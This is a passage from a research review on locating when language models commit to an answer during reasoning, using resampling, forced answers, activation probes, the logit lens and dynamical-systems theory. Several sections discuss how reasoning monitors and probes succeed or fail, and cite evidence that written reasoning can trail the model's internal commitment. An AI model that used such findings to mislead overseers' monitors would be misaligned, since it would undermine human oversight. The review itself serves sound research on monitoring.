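Smoothing reduces the number of continuations needed for an accurate estimate. Bigelow and colleagues first located the breaks, then averaged the estimates at neighbouring positions between them. With 30 continuations at every token, this made the estimates about as accurate as seven times as many continuations would have without smoothing. But the benefit disappeared around the largest forks, which are the most important ones to locate. Resampling at fewer positions made the estimates less accurate around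 forks. The share of probability placed on the wrong answers there rose from 7 percent with a gap of 4 tokens to 16 percent with a gap of 16, where the method effectively missed the fork.

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) point out in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the past of such a curve cannot show which way it will go next. The probability that a run will end correctly already averages over everything the model might write next, as the 60 percent before the word "loss" did in the chair example, so its next change is zero on average. Mathematicians call such a series a martingale. An observer might still learn that a large change is close.

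The same property makes a high probability unlikely to fall far. If 95 percent of continuations end in one answer, the chance that this share ever falls to 50 percent is at most 0.05/0.5, or 10 percent. Both results hold only if the model samples the original text the same way as the continuations. In the forking-paths experiments, the model chose the most likely token at each step of the original text, so those curves could drift predictably.

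A limit on the length of continuations can also create a false jump. Suppose a solution takes 5,000 tokens and each continuation may use only 1,000. Almost no continuations that start before token 4,000 will finish, while many that start later will, even if the model was always going to solve the problem. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested for this by comparing continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Among 178 pairs of a mathematics problem and a small model, many of which showed no jump at all, Bulut found only one in which the text written so far gave a large advantage that a fresh attempt could not match. The earlier text still usually saved computation. In all nine cases where the budgets matched exactly, continuing worked better than starting again.

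### Forcing an early answer

To force an answer after each sentence, Scalena and colleagues closed the model's thinking section and added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They then recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ, which is the probability of the first token of its answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence at which confidence rises most:

i* = argmax (pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to n.

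For reasoning of n sentences, this takes n + 1 short answers, including one with no reasoning at all.

The formula always finds a boundary because every reasoning trace has a largest rise in confidence. The evidence that the change is abrupt comes from 3,119 gpt-oss-20b traces on competition mathematics, in which the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary often came after 13 to 23 percent of the reasoning in Gemma 4, but after 43 to 68 percent in gpt-oss-20b. After the boundary, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its level with no reasoning and its level with the full reasoning.

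Many traces also contained mid-guesses, in which confidence rose above that midpoint for an answer the model later dropped. In gpt-oss-20b, mid-guesses had an average probability of 0.69, and traces that contained them were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem several times, most of its mid-guesses were the same, so they seem to come from the structure of the problem more than from chance. A monitor that checks only whether confidence is high would wrongly flag them as commitments.

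Scalena and colleagues tested which part of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning its answer depends on. They raised or lowered some of the numbers in its reasoning on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, by between 1 and 5. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary and forced an answer there, the answer stayed the same in 61 percent of runs. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers after the boundary, it stayed the same in 95 percent. When they changed half the numbers, these figures fell to 27 and 72 percent.

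The comparison is not quite even. The runs with early errors stopped at the boundary, so the model had no chance to correct the errors in later text. The runs with late errors still contained all the correct working from before the boundary. The test shows that the answer depends mainly on the earlier reasoning, but the later text can still influence it, since heavy corruption of that text changed 28 percent of answers.

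The results also come from selected traces. Scalena and colleagues left out cases where the model answered correctly without reasoning and cases where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. They also left out traces where a different answer began with the same token as the final one (420 and 49 both begin with 4, for example), because the first token cannot distinguish the two answers.

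In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Niall Dalton found a very different pattern in addition, which a model can often do without any reasoning. Forced answers were often correct at the start, much less often in the middle of the reasoning, and correct again near the end. Dalton counts a model as committed only when its forced answer is correct and every later one is too. By that rule, at most 19 percent of the traces in any group were committed halfway through the reasoning. The model may not have lost the answer in the middle, because when an experimenter interrupts a half-finished sum, the most likely thing to write next may be a partial result, such as the digit for one column.

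Zhou and colleagues compared forced answers with resampling at the same points in the text. They chose 90 points at which a small reasoning model gave the correct answer when forced, and inserted a sentence at each one saying that there was an error and giving a wrong answer. An answer forced immediately afterwards was correct in only 32 percent of cases. But when they let the model continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer in 94 percent of cases, about as often as without the misleading sentence. An overseer who relied on forced answers would have seen most of these runs switch to a wrong answer, and might have intervened in runs that would have recovered on their own.

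Without the misleading sentence, the two methods agreed much better. At 379 points selected regardless of how the run ended, all with a correct forced answer, about 96 percent of continuations kept that answer, and most of the exceptions came from a few problems. A correct forced answer therefore usually predicts the outcome well, at least for this model on mathematics. A wrong one early in the reasoning is much less predictive, because it may be an interim guess or a partial result.

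### Reading the answer from activations

A probe can track a model's answer without interrupting the text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict which of four options two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, would finally choose. Probes that used the activations at a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which combine the activations from all the tokens so far and learn how much weight to give each one. They compared these probes with forced answers and with a text monitor, a second language model used to identify which answer, if any, the written reasoning had reached.

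On MMLU-Redux, where most questions require only recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the monitor could identify the answer from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder questions the answer became identifiable from the text at about the same rate as from the activations. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller gap between the two sets.

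They also asked whether a model that writes "wait" and reconsiders is changing its answer. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90 percent throughout. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realisations made up 2.0 percent of the steps in those traces and 4.5 percent in the others. These steps were more common when the answer was unsettled, but they also appeared when the answer never changed.

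The language of reconsideration also doesn't reliably show when a shift happens. Boppana and colleagues found that for DeepSeek-R1 on the easier questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. They did not find this link on the harder questions, and in GPT-OSS the language tended to come before the jump. The results also changed with the number of steps they looked at. Scalena and colleagues similarly found that words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common after the commitment boundary as before it.

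A probe can give a confident reading while the model's answer is still provisional. On a question about Python 3, the probe assigned 90 percent confidence to an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the difference between the versions came up in the model's reasoning, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

The logit lens is a related method that needs no training. It applies the model's final output calculation to the activations of earlier layers, to see which tokens those layers already favour. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted a model as committed at a step if the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 30 percent, and checked whether the text had stated that answer yet. The logit lens and the text agreed at 61.9 percent of steps on average across nine models and seven benchmarks.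 In 58 percent of the mismatches they classified, the logit lens reading had stopped changing while the text continued. Because they tracked only the correct answer, a model that had settled on a wrong answer would have been counted as uncommitted.

A probe's score may also reflect the question more than the run. Hard questions often end in wrong answers, so a probe that detects difficulty can predict failure well across many questions without detecting anything about how a particular attempt is going. Bulut shows that the overall AUC is a weighted average of two parts:

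AUC = λ · AUC(same question) + (1 − λ) · AUC(different questions).

Here λ is the share of comparisons between a successful and a failed run in which both runs answer the same question. If a dataset has only one run per question, λ is zero, and the score doesn't measure differences between attempts at the same question. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that seemed to predict success from the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 across questions but 0.496 between runs of the same question, which is no better than chance.

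That probe predicted correctness, but probes that predict the final answer need the same check. If nearly every run of an easy question ends in option B, a probe can predict B from the question alone. Resampling would also show commitment from the first token, so the two methods would agree without either having found a point in the reasoning where the outcome changed.

Once trained, a probe adds very little computation per token, but it needs access to the model's activations and labelled examples to train on. Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to label each sentence as no guess, mid-guess or final guess, so their probes may have inherited that method's errors. On new problems from the same benchmark, the probes detected the final guess at the boundary or within two sentences after it in 98 percent of traces for Qwen3-14B, 92 percent for gpt-oss-20b and 62 percent for Gemma 4. They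 identified the exact sentence in only 4 to 27 percent of traces. This is accurate enough to stop the reasoning early and save tokens, but intervening before the model commits would require an earlier signal.

### Scoring a fixed set of answers

Zhang and colleagues define commitment without a trained probe, using the model's own probabilities for a fixed set of answers. For a yes/no question, let S(yes) be the logarithm of the probability that the model would next write a complete phrase such as "Verdict: yes", and define S(no) in the same way. Their measure is the difference,

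δ = S(yes) − S(no).

If these are the only two options, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). A δ of 0 means even odds, and a δ of 2, the threshold in their definition of commitment, means an 88 percent probability of "yes".

They tested this mainly on simple questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required the model to give its answer on the last of five lines. Qwen3-4B committed 17 to 31 tokens before stating its answer, depending on the version of the task. In a repeat with stricter formatting, the gap was only about 4 to 14 tokens, so its length depends heavily on the template. A warning would have to come before the commitment itself, so this gap doesn't measure a warning's lead time.

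Because the definition also requires the answer to keep its lead, it can be applied only in hindsight. Zhang and colleagues tried a simple live rule that counted the model as committed as soon as δ reached 2 in either direction and the same answer had led for three tokens. In the three versions of the even-or-odd task, where the leading answer changed between two and seven times per run on average, the answer identified by the rule matched the eventual one in only 51 or 52 percent of runs. In a task comparing two sums, where changes were rarer, the rule was right 95 percent of the time.

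Rules tuned on other runs of the same task reached 90 to 100 percent. In the even-or-odd versions, this was partly because they waited until the model was at least 65 percent of the way to its verdict. A rule can do this when every reply has five lines, but someone monitoring open-ended reasoning does not know how much is left.

The method also requires a list of possible answers in advance, and the result can depend on how they are worded. When Zhang and colleagues scored only the words "yes" and "no" instead of the complete phrases, the leading answer changed at up to 11 percent of positions.

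### Different dates for the same text

Suppose a model reasons for eight sentences and answers 12. With invented numbers, resampling and forced answers might give these results:

| Sentences so far | Continuations that end in 12 | Probability of 12 when forced | Most likely forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 5% | 7 |
| 1 | 92% | 6% | 7 |
| 2 | 93% | 10% | 8 |
| 3 | 95% | 80% | 12 |
| 4 | 96% | 85% | 12 |
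| 5 | 96% | 40% | 6 |
| 6 | 98% | 92% | 12 |
| 7 | 99% | 97% | 12 |
| 8 (states the answer) | 99% | 99% | 12 |

The model had committed before it wrote anything, if commitment is measured by resampling with a threshold of 88 percent. The commitment boundary is sentence 3, where the forced probability rises by 70 percentage points. Dalton's rule gives sentence 6, because a partial result briefly becomes the leading answer at sentence 5. A reader would learn the answer only at sentence 8. A drop like the one at sentence 5 never occurred in the traces that Scalena and colleagues kept, but such drops often occurred in Dalton's addition problems.

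The measured time of commitment can also depend on how often the model's leading answer is checked. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images, and dated commitment to the first of five checkpoints after which the wrong option stayed in the lead. By this rule, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had committed to its wrong answer by the midpoint of its reasoning in 33.8 percent of errors. With only five checkpoints, this method would miss a brief change of lead between two of them.

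These differences may explain why researchers disagree about what determines when a model commits to an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that model family mattered most, Boppana and colleagues emphasised question difficulty, and Li and colleagues found larger differences between benchmarks than between models. Scalena and colleagues had removed the problems that their models could answer without reasoning, which left fewer easy questions and could have hidden an effect of difficulty.

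Resampling comes closest to measuring commitment in the sense of an outcome that is highly probable and stays so. Forcing an answer tests whether the reasoning so far is enough to produce the answer. In the table, the model completes the essential calculation in sentence 3, but the run was already very likely to end in 12. A signal just before sentence 3 would predict that the calculation was about to be completed, which would help someone who wanted to save tokens. It would not help an overseer trying to prevent a wrong answer, who needs to find forks like the one at "Mia".

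Researchers could check which kind of point they have found without resampling the whole text by locating the boundary with forced answers, then drawing 200 continuations from just before it and 200 from just after. At 500 tokens each, the continuations would total 200,000 tokens. If both sets had the same distribution of final answers, the boundary was not a fork.

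## Does text generation meet the conditions for slowing down?

To apply the theory of critical slowing down to a language model, researchers have to identify a variable that returns to a resting state after a disturbance, random noise that disturbs it, and a condition that changes slowly. Noise is easy to find in text generation, but the variable and the slowly changing condition are much harder to find.

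### The parts and their counterparts

The state of a system is everything that determines how it can develop next. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the whole text so far as the state of a model that is generating text. Each new token makes the text longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state. Only a summary of the text, such as the probability of one answer or the position of the activations along one direction, can return to an earlier value, as a lake can return to its usual amount of algae.

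As in ecology, whether a warning appears can depend on which summary of the system is tracked. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* gives the example of a system with inertia, where the autocorrelation of position rises as the tipping point approaches, while that of velocity settles at a value set by friction. By analogy, a monitor that tracked how much a model's activations change at each token might miss a slowdown that the activations themselves would show.

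The clearest resting state in text generation is a repetition loop, in which the model writes the same phrase over and over. It leaves the loop when the software happens to draw a different token. The network gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. Farid shows that at low temperature the chance of leaving during one cycle of the loop is approximately

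m · e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the smallest gap between the logit of a repeated token and that of a rival, m is the number of rivals at that gap, and T is the temperature. With one rival and a gap of 5, the chance is about 0.7 percent at a temperature of 1 and 0.005 percent at 0.5. This is the same exponential dependence on noise as in the escape of a ball from a valley. In twelve loops of GPT-2, the measured dependence on temperature was within 12 percent of this prediction.

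There is less evidence that answers have resting states. Farid treats it as a conjecture that long coherent stretches of text are long-lived states of this kind. The best hint comes from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which a model usually returned to the correct answer after they inserted a misleading sentence. They measured whether the model recovered, but not how quickly.

Random sampling supplies the noise, and the temperature sets its strength, with no noise at a temperature of 0. But the formulas assume many small pushes, and a single sampled token can be a very large one. In the chair example, the word "loss" cut the chance of a correct answer from 60 to 8 percent. Farid notes the same difference for loops, where the sampler gets out in one step, whereas a particle has to diffuse up to the top of the barrier.

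The slowly changing condition is harder to find. The weights never change while a model generates text, and users normally keep the temperature fixed too, so only the text changes. In a repetition loop, the added text makes the resting state more stable, because each repetition raises the probability that the model will repeat the phrase again. In Farid's measurements, the gap Δ grew with each cycle and then levelled off, the opposite of what happens when a state loses stability.

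The growing text could still weaken some other resting state, such as a tentative answer. The text would then be both the state and the outside condition, so both would change at every token. The theory requires the condition to change much more slowly than the system recovers, and ordinary generation doesn't guarantee that.

A modified form of generation has the necessary bifurcations. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) replaced the sampled token with an average over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and fed it back to the model after a fixed prompt. Because the input never grew, the model could return to an earlier state. In a small Qwen model, cycles appeared and vanished at true folds when Jones changed the temperature or the strength of steering. Jones also used the network's derivatives to predict how long the system would linger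 where a cycle had just vanished, and 42 of 48 predictions were accurate to within one step of a simplified map.

A trained transformer can therefore produce the kind of threshold that comes after slowing down. But Jones points out that generating text by sampling, with the text growing as it goes, is a different system. The temperature and steering also stayed fixed within each run, so no run approached a fold gradually.

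### Why the outcome probability does not recover

The main theoretical obstacle follows from the definitions, without any experiment. Let o be the probability that a run will end in a particular answer, given the text so far. If the model samples its next token w with probability p(w), then

o(now) = Σ p(w) · o(after w).

Zhou and colleagues pointed out that this makes o a martingale, meaning that its next change is zero on average. An outcome probability that has just risen from 50 to 70 percent therefore has no tendency to return to 50, whereas a lake with an unusual amount of algae tends to return to normal.

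The same definition limits how much o can move. Call the next change d. Since d is zero on average, the average of (o + d)² is o² plus the average of d². Each step therefore raises the average of o² by exactly the average squared change. At the end of the run, o is either 0 or 1, so o² equals o, and its average is still the value from which o started. The expected total of all squared changes from now to the end is therefore

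o − o² = o(1 − o).

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, prove the general result that when someone revises beliefs rationally, the expected movement of the beliefs equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. It applies here because o is the belief of an ideal observer who knows all the model's probabilities.

At o = 0.5, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. A single jump to 0 or 1 produces this total, since 0.5² = 0.25. So do 25 steps of 0.1, since 25 × 0.1² = 0.25. A random walk with steps of 0.1 takes 25 steps on average to get from 0.5 to 0 or 1. The definitions allow both kinds of path, so they cannot explain why the measured curves contain sharp forks.

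The quantity o(1 − o) also measures the uncertainty that remains. It is 0.25 at even odds and 0 at certainty, and on average it can only fall. In the chair example, it is 0.24 before the model writes "profit" or "loss". The expected squared change at that one word is

0.55 × 0.35² + 0.40 × 0.52² + 0.05 × 0.30² ≈ 0.18,

which leaves 0.06 for the rest of the answer. A single word accounts for three quarters of all the expected movement. In an individual run the uncertainty can rise, for instance when a leading answer loses ground, but such rises cannot be the rule.

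This changes what the usual warning signs mean. Suppose o moves in steps of 0.02, so that it takes 625 steps on average to get from even odds to certainty. Its lag-1 autocorrelation in a window of 100 steps will typically be about 0.95 throughout. An ecologist who saw that value in a lake might suspect that it was close to tipping, but the value is normal for o, because a series that never recovers from its last change always stays close to its recent values.

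The variance need not rise either. If o stays at 0.5 and then jumps to 1, its variance before the jump is zero. If o moves in steps of equal size, its fluctuations don't grow. As o gets close to 0 or 1, its changes must shrink on average, because at 0.95 the expected sum of all remaining squared changes is less than 0.05.

Sampling noise is a further complication, because the errors in the estimates of o at successive tokens are independent. Where o is flat, the measured curve varies only because of this noise, so its autocorrelation is near 0. When o drops from 0.6 to 0.08, as it does at "loss", the autocorrelation climbs to about 0.9 by the time the drop is in the middle of the window (assuming 30 continuations per token). A plot would show this strong rise just after the fork, too late to give any warning.

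A martingale can still have predictable step sizes. Just before the model writes "profit" or "loss", the next change in o is certain to be large, even though its average is zero. An observer could learn this from the model's next-word probabilities and some knowledge of how each word would change o, but not necessarily from the past values of o.

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, study a series that is easy to confuse with this one. They add up the differences between the tokens a model draws and the probabilities it gave them, and prove that this running total is a martingale. A choice between "so" and "therefore" contributes a lot to their total but may leave o unchanged.

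### Where the argument stops applying

The derivation does not cover the curves of Bigelow and colleagues, because their original text always uses the most likely token while their continuations are sampled at random. In the chair example, a model that picks the most likely token always writes "profit", so o always rises from 60 to 95 percent. If the continuations also used the most likely token, every run from a given point would be identical, and o would be 0 or 100 percent from the start.

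The derivation does not apply to forced answers either, and the model's confidence in them often rises predictably as the reasoning progresses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports a related failure. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers added to the prompt, its average probabilities drifted noticeably over the first few rounds. The drift almost disappeared when the prompt already contained several independently drawn answers.

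*Martingale Score* (2025) uses such failures to measure entrenchment. It compares the belief a model expresses early with how much that belief later changes. A positive relationship means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already favoured. Expressed beliefs could therefore show a real trend that comes from a bias in how the model updates them.

The definition of sampling also doesn't prevent hidden states, the activations inside the network, from returning to typical values after a disturbance, or from doing so more and more slowly. If critical slowing down occurs in language models, the activations are a more plausible place to look for it than the outcome probability.

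### Evidence for dynamics in the hidden states

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) fitted equations of motion to hidden states. They recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each sentence in about 9,800 pieces of reasoning from eight models, and kept the 40 directions with the most variation, which hold about half of the variance. In their drift-diffusion model, the next state is the current state plus a systematic movement (the drift) and random noise. The drift and noise depend on which of four hidden regimes the model is in. Carson and Reisizadeh interpret these regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring, putting together an answer or being stuck in a failing loop.

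The four-regime model explained 68 percent of the variance in the next hidden state on new data, compared with 51 percent for a single linear equation. In a separate comparison using the same 40 directions for both, the figures were 74 percent with four regimes and 58 percent with one. Hidden states are therefore partly predictable, and switching between regimes describes their movement better than a single rule does. The fitted equations carried over less well to other model families. Those fitted to Llama-2-70B explained 73 percent of the variance for the same model and task, but 48 percent for Mistral-7B.

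These results do not point to critical slowing down. The drift equation stays the same within each regime, so the rate of recovery can't decline as a switch approaches. The chance of switching depends only on the current regime, so a regime that has lasted for twenty sentences is no closer to ending than one that has just begun. Carson and Reisizadeh compare the regimes to valleys, with noise carrying a particle from one to another. A gradual decline would also be hard to find in their data, which contain only about four sentence-to-sentence steps per run.

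In a second test with longer runs, Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B reasoned for about 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination, and the researchers inserted misleading prompts at planned points in some runs. After each sentence, they asked the model whether a false claim was true and recorded the probability of "true" relative to "false". In most runs, this probability stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1. A version with three regimes predicted the final belief correctly in 88 percent of runs for Llama and 85 percent for Gemma. Carson and Reisizadeh give two inconsistent sets of figures for the simpler methods, ranging from 52 to 78 percent, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

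The pushes in this test came from outside the model, and the rapid shifts in belief disappeared when the researchers removed those pushes from their simulations. The experiment is therefore closer to tipping by an external shock than to a model reaching a false belief through its own reasoning. Part of the accuracy may also come from recognising which runs contained misleading prompts.

Johnson, Huo and Li (2026), in *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, reduced the hidden state to a single number. They found the direction that separates highly repetitive runs of Llama-3.1-70B from less repetitive ones, and called the position along it x. They propose that x changes from token to token according to

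x(next) = a + b·x − c·x³ + κ·x(previous) + noise.

If κ is zero and x is near a resting point at 0, a small deviation shrinks to a fraction b of its size at each token. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then b, and slowing down would mean b rises towards 1 during a run. The cubic term could create two stable states. The average of x over a run predicted repetition well, and pushing the activations along this direction made the text more repetitive.

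The data support the variable better than they support the equation. With only the current value of x, straight-line equations predicted the next value about as well as curved ones, so the fits give no clear evidence of two stable states. Adding the previous value improved the predictions at all 14 temperatures, so the current x alone does not fully describe the state. Johnson and colleagues allowed b to differ between temperatures but did not test whether it rises within a run before the text becomes repetitive. They studied repetition, and the choice of an answer may behave differently.

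### A drifting average that crosses a line

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, offer an explanation of tipping that requires no randomness. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from earlier parts of the text. In their simplest model, the internal state r is a weighted average of two vectors: A for the prompt and B for the acceptable output the model has written so far. A third vector, D, represents undesirable output. If f is the prompt's share of the weight, then

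r = f·A + (1 − f)·B.

The model writes more B when r is more similar to B than to D, measured by the dot product. It tips to D when the difference, x = r·(D − B), rises above zero.

Suppose that A·(D − B) = −3 and B·(D − B) = 1. The prompt then favours acceptable output, but the acceptable output itself slightly favours D. The crossing condition is −3f + (1 − f) = 0, so the model tips when the prompt's share falls below one quarter. If attention treats the prompt and every output equally, this happens as follows:

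| B outputs so far | Prompt's share f | x | Favoured next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −3 | B |
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | B |
| 2 | 1/3 | −0.33 | B |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0 | tie |
| 4 | 1/5 | 0.2 | D |

The text changes abruptly, but x moves smoothly towards a fixed line. Its steps get smaller as it approaches because each new output makes up a smaller part of a longer text. This could look like slowing down, but the system is not recovering from disturbances, and no resting state loses its stability. If this model is right, the best warning would be the distance between x and the line, because the variance of x gives no information about where the line is.

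Huo and Johnson tested a version of this rule on seven older GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models with up to 12 billion parameters. They used a few sample phrases to locate B and D among the activations, without training a classifier. The rule correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, but the test did not cover when a delayed shift would happen. The result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the cases were unevenly divided between the two categories and not fully independent. The formula also leaves out much of a real transformer, although Huo and Johnson found that GPT-2 could still tip into repetition when they kept only its attention layers.

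### A predicted threshold that the equation does not contain

The most direct claim of critical slowing down in a model's reasoning comes from Carson (2025), in *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality*. Carson imagines a "severity" x between 0 and 1, which measures how biased or toxic the reasoning has become, and proposes that its average rate of change is

αx(1 − x) − βx² + γ.

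Here α is the tendency of bias to reinforce itself, β is the strength of the model's safety training, and γ is a small constant source of new bias. According to Carson, severity stays low when β is larger than α and grows uncontrollably when α is larger, with critical slowing down near α = β. The work contains no measurements of language models.

The equation does not support the claim. When γ is zero, the rate of change is αx − (α + β)x², which is zero at x = 0 and at x = α/(α + β). Near the second point, a small deviation shrinks at the rate α, whatever the value of β. With α = 1, raising β from 0.5 to 2 moves this resting point from 0.67 to 0.33, but the recovery rate stays at 1 throughout, including at α = β, where the resting point is 0.5. The point at x = 0 is unstable for every positive α, so even strong safety training does not hold severity at zero. A positive γ makes recovery faster.

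Severity in this equation therefore changes smoothly with α and β, and recovery slows only if γ is close to zero and α becomes small. A different equation could have a real threshold, but someone would have to show that it describes a language model. Carson acknowledges that estimating these quantities from real text would require controlled experiments and a reliable measure of severity.

### Sharp changes between tasks and temperatures

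Some studies describe abrupt changes in language models as phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as boiling. These studies usually compare separate runs under different conditions. For example, Johnson and colleagues found that the output of eleven models changed from mostly repetitive to mostly varied as the sampling temperature rose, with the two equally common at temperatures between 0.43 and 0.56. They kept the temperature constant within each run, so the result does not show that any run approached a threshold as it progressed.

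Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, varied the difficulty of a task instead. Language-model agents had to keep track of a simulated world, such as the positions of objects in a set of rooms and containers. In this puzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer search placed the drop at about 14 for Claude Haiku 4.5, about 19 for GPT-4o mini and about 10 for Llama-3 70B. They use "phase transition" only to describe this steep drop, and do not claim that it is one in the strict physical sense.

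The number of things an agent had to track did not increase during a run. An agent with 14 had to track all of them from its first step, so a steep curve across tasks doesn't imply that an agent becomes gradually less stable before it fails.

Song and Cai also examined failed runs. In 71 to 78 percent of them, the agent's record of the world became mostly wrong before the agent's first invalid action, by a median of two steps. The record's average accuracy fell from 79–88 percent three steps before that action to 37–46 percent at the action. These measurements establish a sequence of events within runs, but this differs from an early warning signal in the ecological sense. The record is already wrong when the warning appears, and the true state of the world is available only from the simulator.

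The smooth average may also hide sudden failures. If each agent loses track in a single step, but at different times before its invalid action, the average over many agents still declines gradually. Song and Cai calculated these figures only for runs that collapsed, so the figures don't show how often agents recover after a similar drop in accuracy.

### The type of tipping

The abrupt jumps in sampled text most resemble noise-induced tipping, because only the random draw separates a run that continues with "profit" from one that continues with "loss". This conclusion is firm because it follows from how sampling works, but it is less certain that the jump is an escape from a stable state. Farid has shown such an escape for repetition loops, where the barrier can be calculated from the logits, but nobody has measured a comparable barrier around an answer.

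The comparison fails when the model always takes the most likely token, because there is no noise. Huo and Johnson's drifting average is one candidate for such cases, but its support comes from a small test on old models.

Bifurcation-induced tipping, the only type for which theory predicts critical slowing down, remains possible in the hidden states. To find it, researchers would have to measure recovery during a run. Farid lists a closely related quantity, the rate at which a small error grows or shrinks over the following tokens, as an open problem. Researchers could test for slowing down directly by inserting the same small error at successive points before a known fork and counting how many tokens pass before its effect on the activations fades. An increase in that number as the fork approached would be evidence of slowing down.

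## Do warning signs appear before a model commits?

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of the ecological warning signs on a language model's reasoning. Such a test would calculate lag-1 autocorrelation, rolling variance or flickering from the model's activations or token probabilities, and check whether they change before the model commits, with the point of commitment located independently. The existing evidence is indirect and comes from studies that apply the same statistics to other series, such as human conversations, or use different statistics to predict when a model will fail.

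### The same statistics in other settings

The closest application to text is *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* (2026), which compares online discussions that broke down with discussions that stayed civil. It measures how far the participants diverge in emotional meaning and calculates the variance of that measure over five turns at a time. The trend in this variance before a breakdown differed from the trend before a civil ending by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the trends are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC of only 0.57. A simpler measure of differences in vocabulary reached about 0.60. The variance was falling in both groups near the end of the discussions, so an alarm triggered by rising variance would usually not have gone off in the last five turns.

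Language models also show critical slowing down, though not within a single run. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) tracks the probability that a given word in a model's text is a proper noun. At intermediate temperatures, this probability took longer to settle at its long-run value. But this result compares different temperatures, and the temperature stays the same while the model writes. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports that, during training, the variance in the length of a model's solutions peaks as its accuracy on a problem jumps. Because the two coincide, the peak would not give advance warning of the jump even during training. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proposes formulas to detect when reasoning is nearing a stability limit, but leaves precise numerical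 estimates to future work.

### Uncertainty as a sign of failure

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, looked for signs of failure in token probabilities, which need no access to activations. At each token t, they calculated

I(t) = D(t) + H(t),

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution and D measures how much that distribution differs from the one before it. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, or 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. The score for a run is the highest value of I that it reaches.

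On 300 school mathematics problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.68 for a small Qwen model and 0.66 to 0.74 for a small Llama model, depending on the temperature. When computed from only the first 50 tokens, the score had an AUC of 0.605 for Qwen and 0.665 for Llama at temperature 0. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, so the first 50 tokens were a large part of them.

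D, the part of the signal that measures change, added little. On its own, it had an AUC of about 0.52 for the Llama model because it was nearly constant. The likely next tokens usually differ from one position to the next, even in steady text. For example, "the" is likely after "calculate", and "profit" is likely after "the". Most of the predictive power therefore came from entropy, which does not measure how fast the model recovers from disturbances.

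Answers were also correct more often when the peak came early. In 100 other runs of the Llama model, 46 percent of answers were correct when the peak came in the first quarter of the run, compared with only 2 of 14 (14 percent) when it came in the second half. These runs may not be comparable with the main experiment, because the model got about 38 percent of the problems right here and only 9 to 12 percent there. Chen and colleagues found the same ordering when they looked for the peak within a fixed early window. But in live use, an overseer can't identify a run's highest peak until the run ends.

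The signal can also reverse, as it did on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning, where higher scores went with correct answers. Few answers were correct, and most of the errors came from runs that looked stable throughout. The mathematics results use one run per problem at each setting, so a high AUC may show only that hard problems make the model uncertain. Bulut's check on probes would expose this weakness.

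### A "commitment point" for a whole dataset

*How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) tests how much of an answer a classifier needs to predict failure. The classifier's inputs are the average and maximum of five uncertainty measures, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens, over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. If the best of these lengths predicts failure better than the full text does, the paper calls that length the commitment point.

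This commitment point is a property of a model and a dataset, so it doesn't show where the model commits in any one run. If the classifier works best with the first 512 tokens, then 512 is the commitment point for every answer in the dataset, including one the model settled at token 50 and one it settled at token 1,500.

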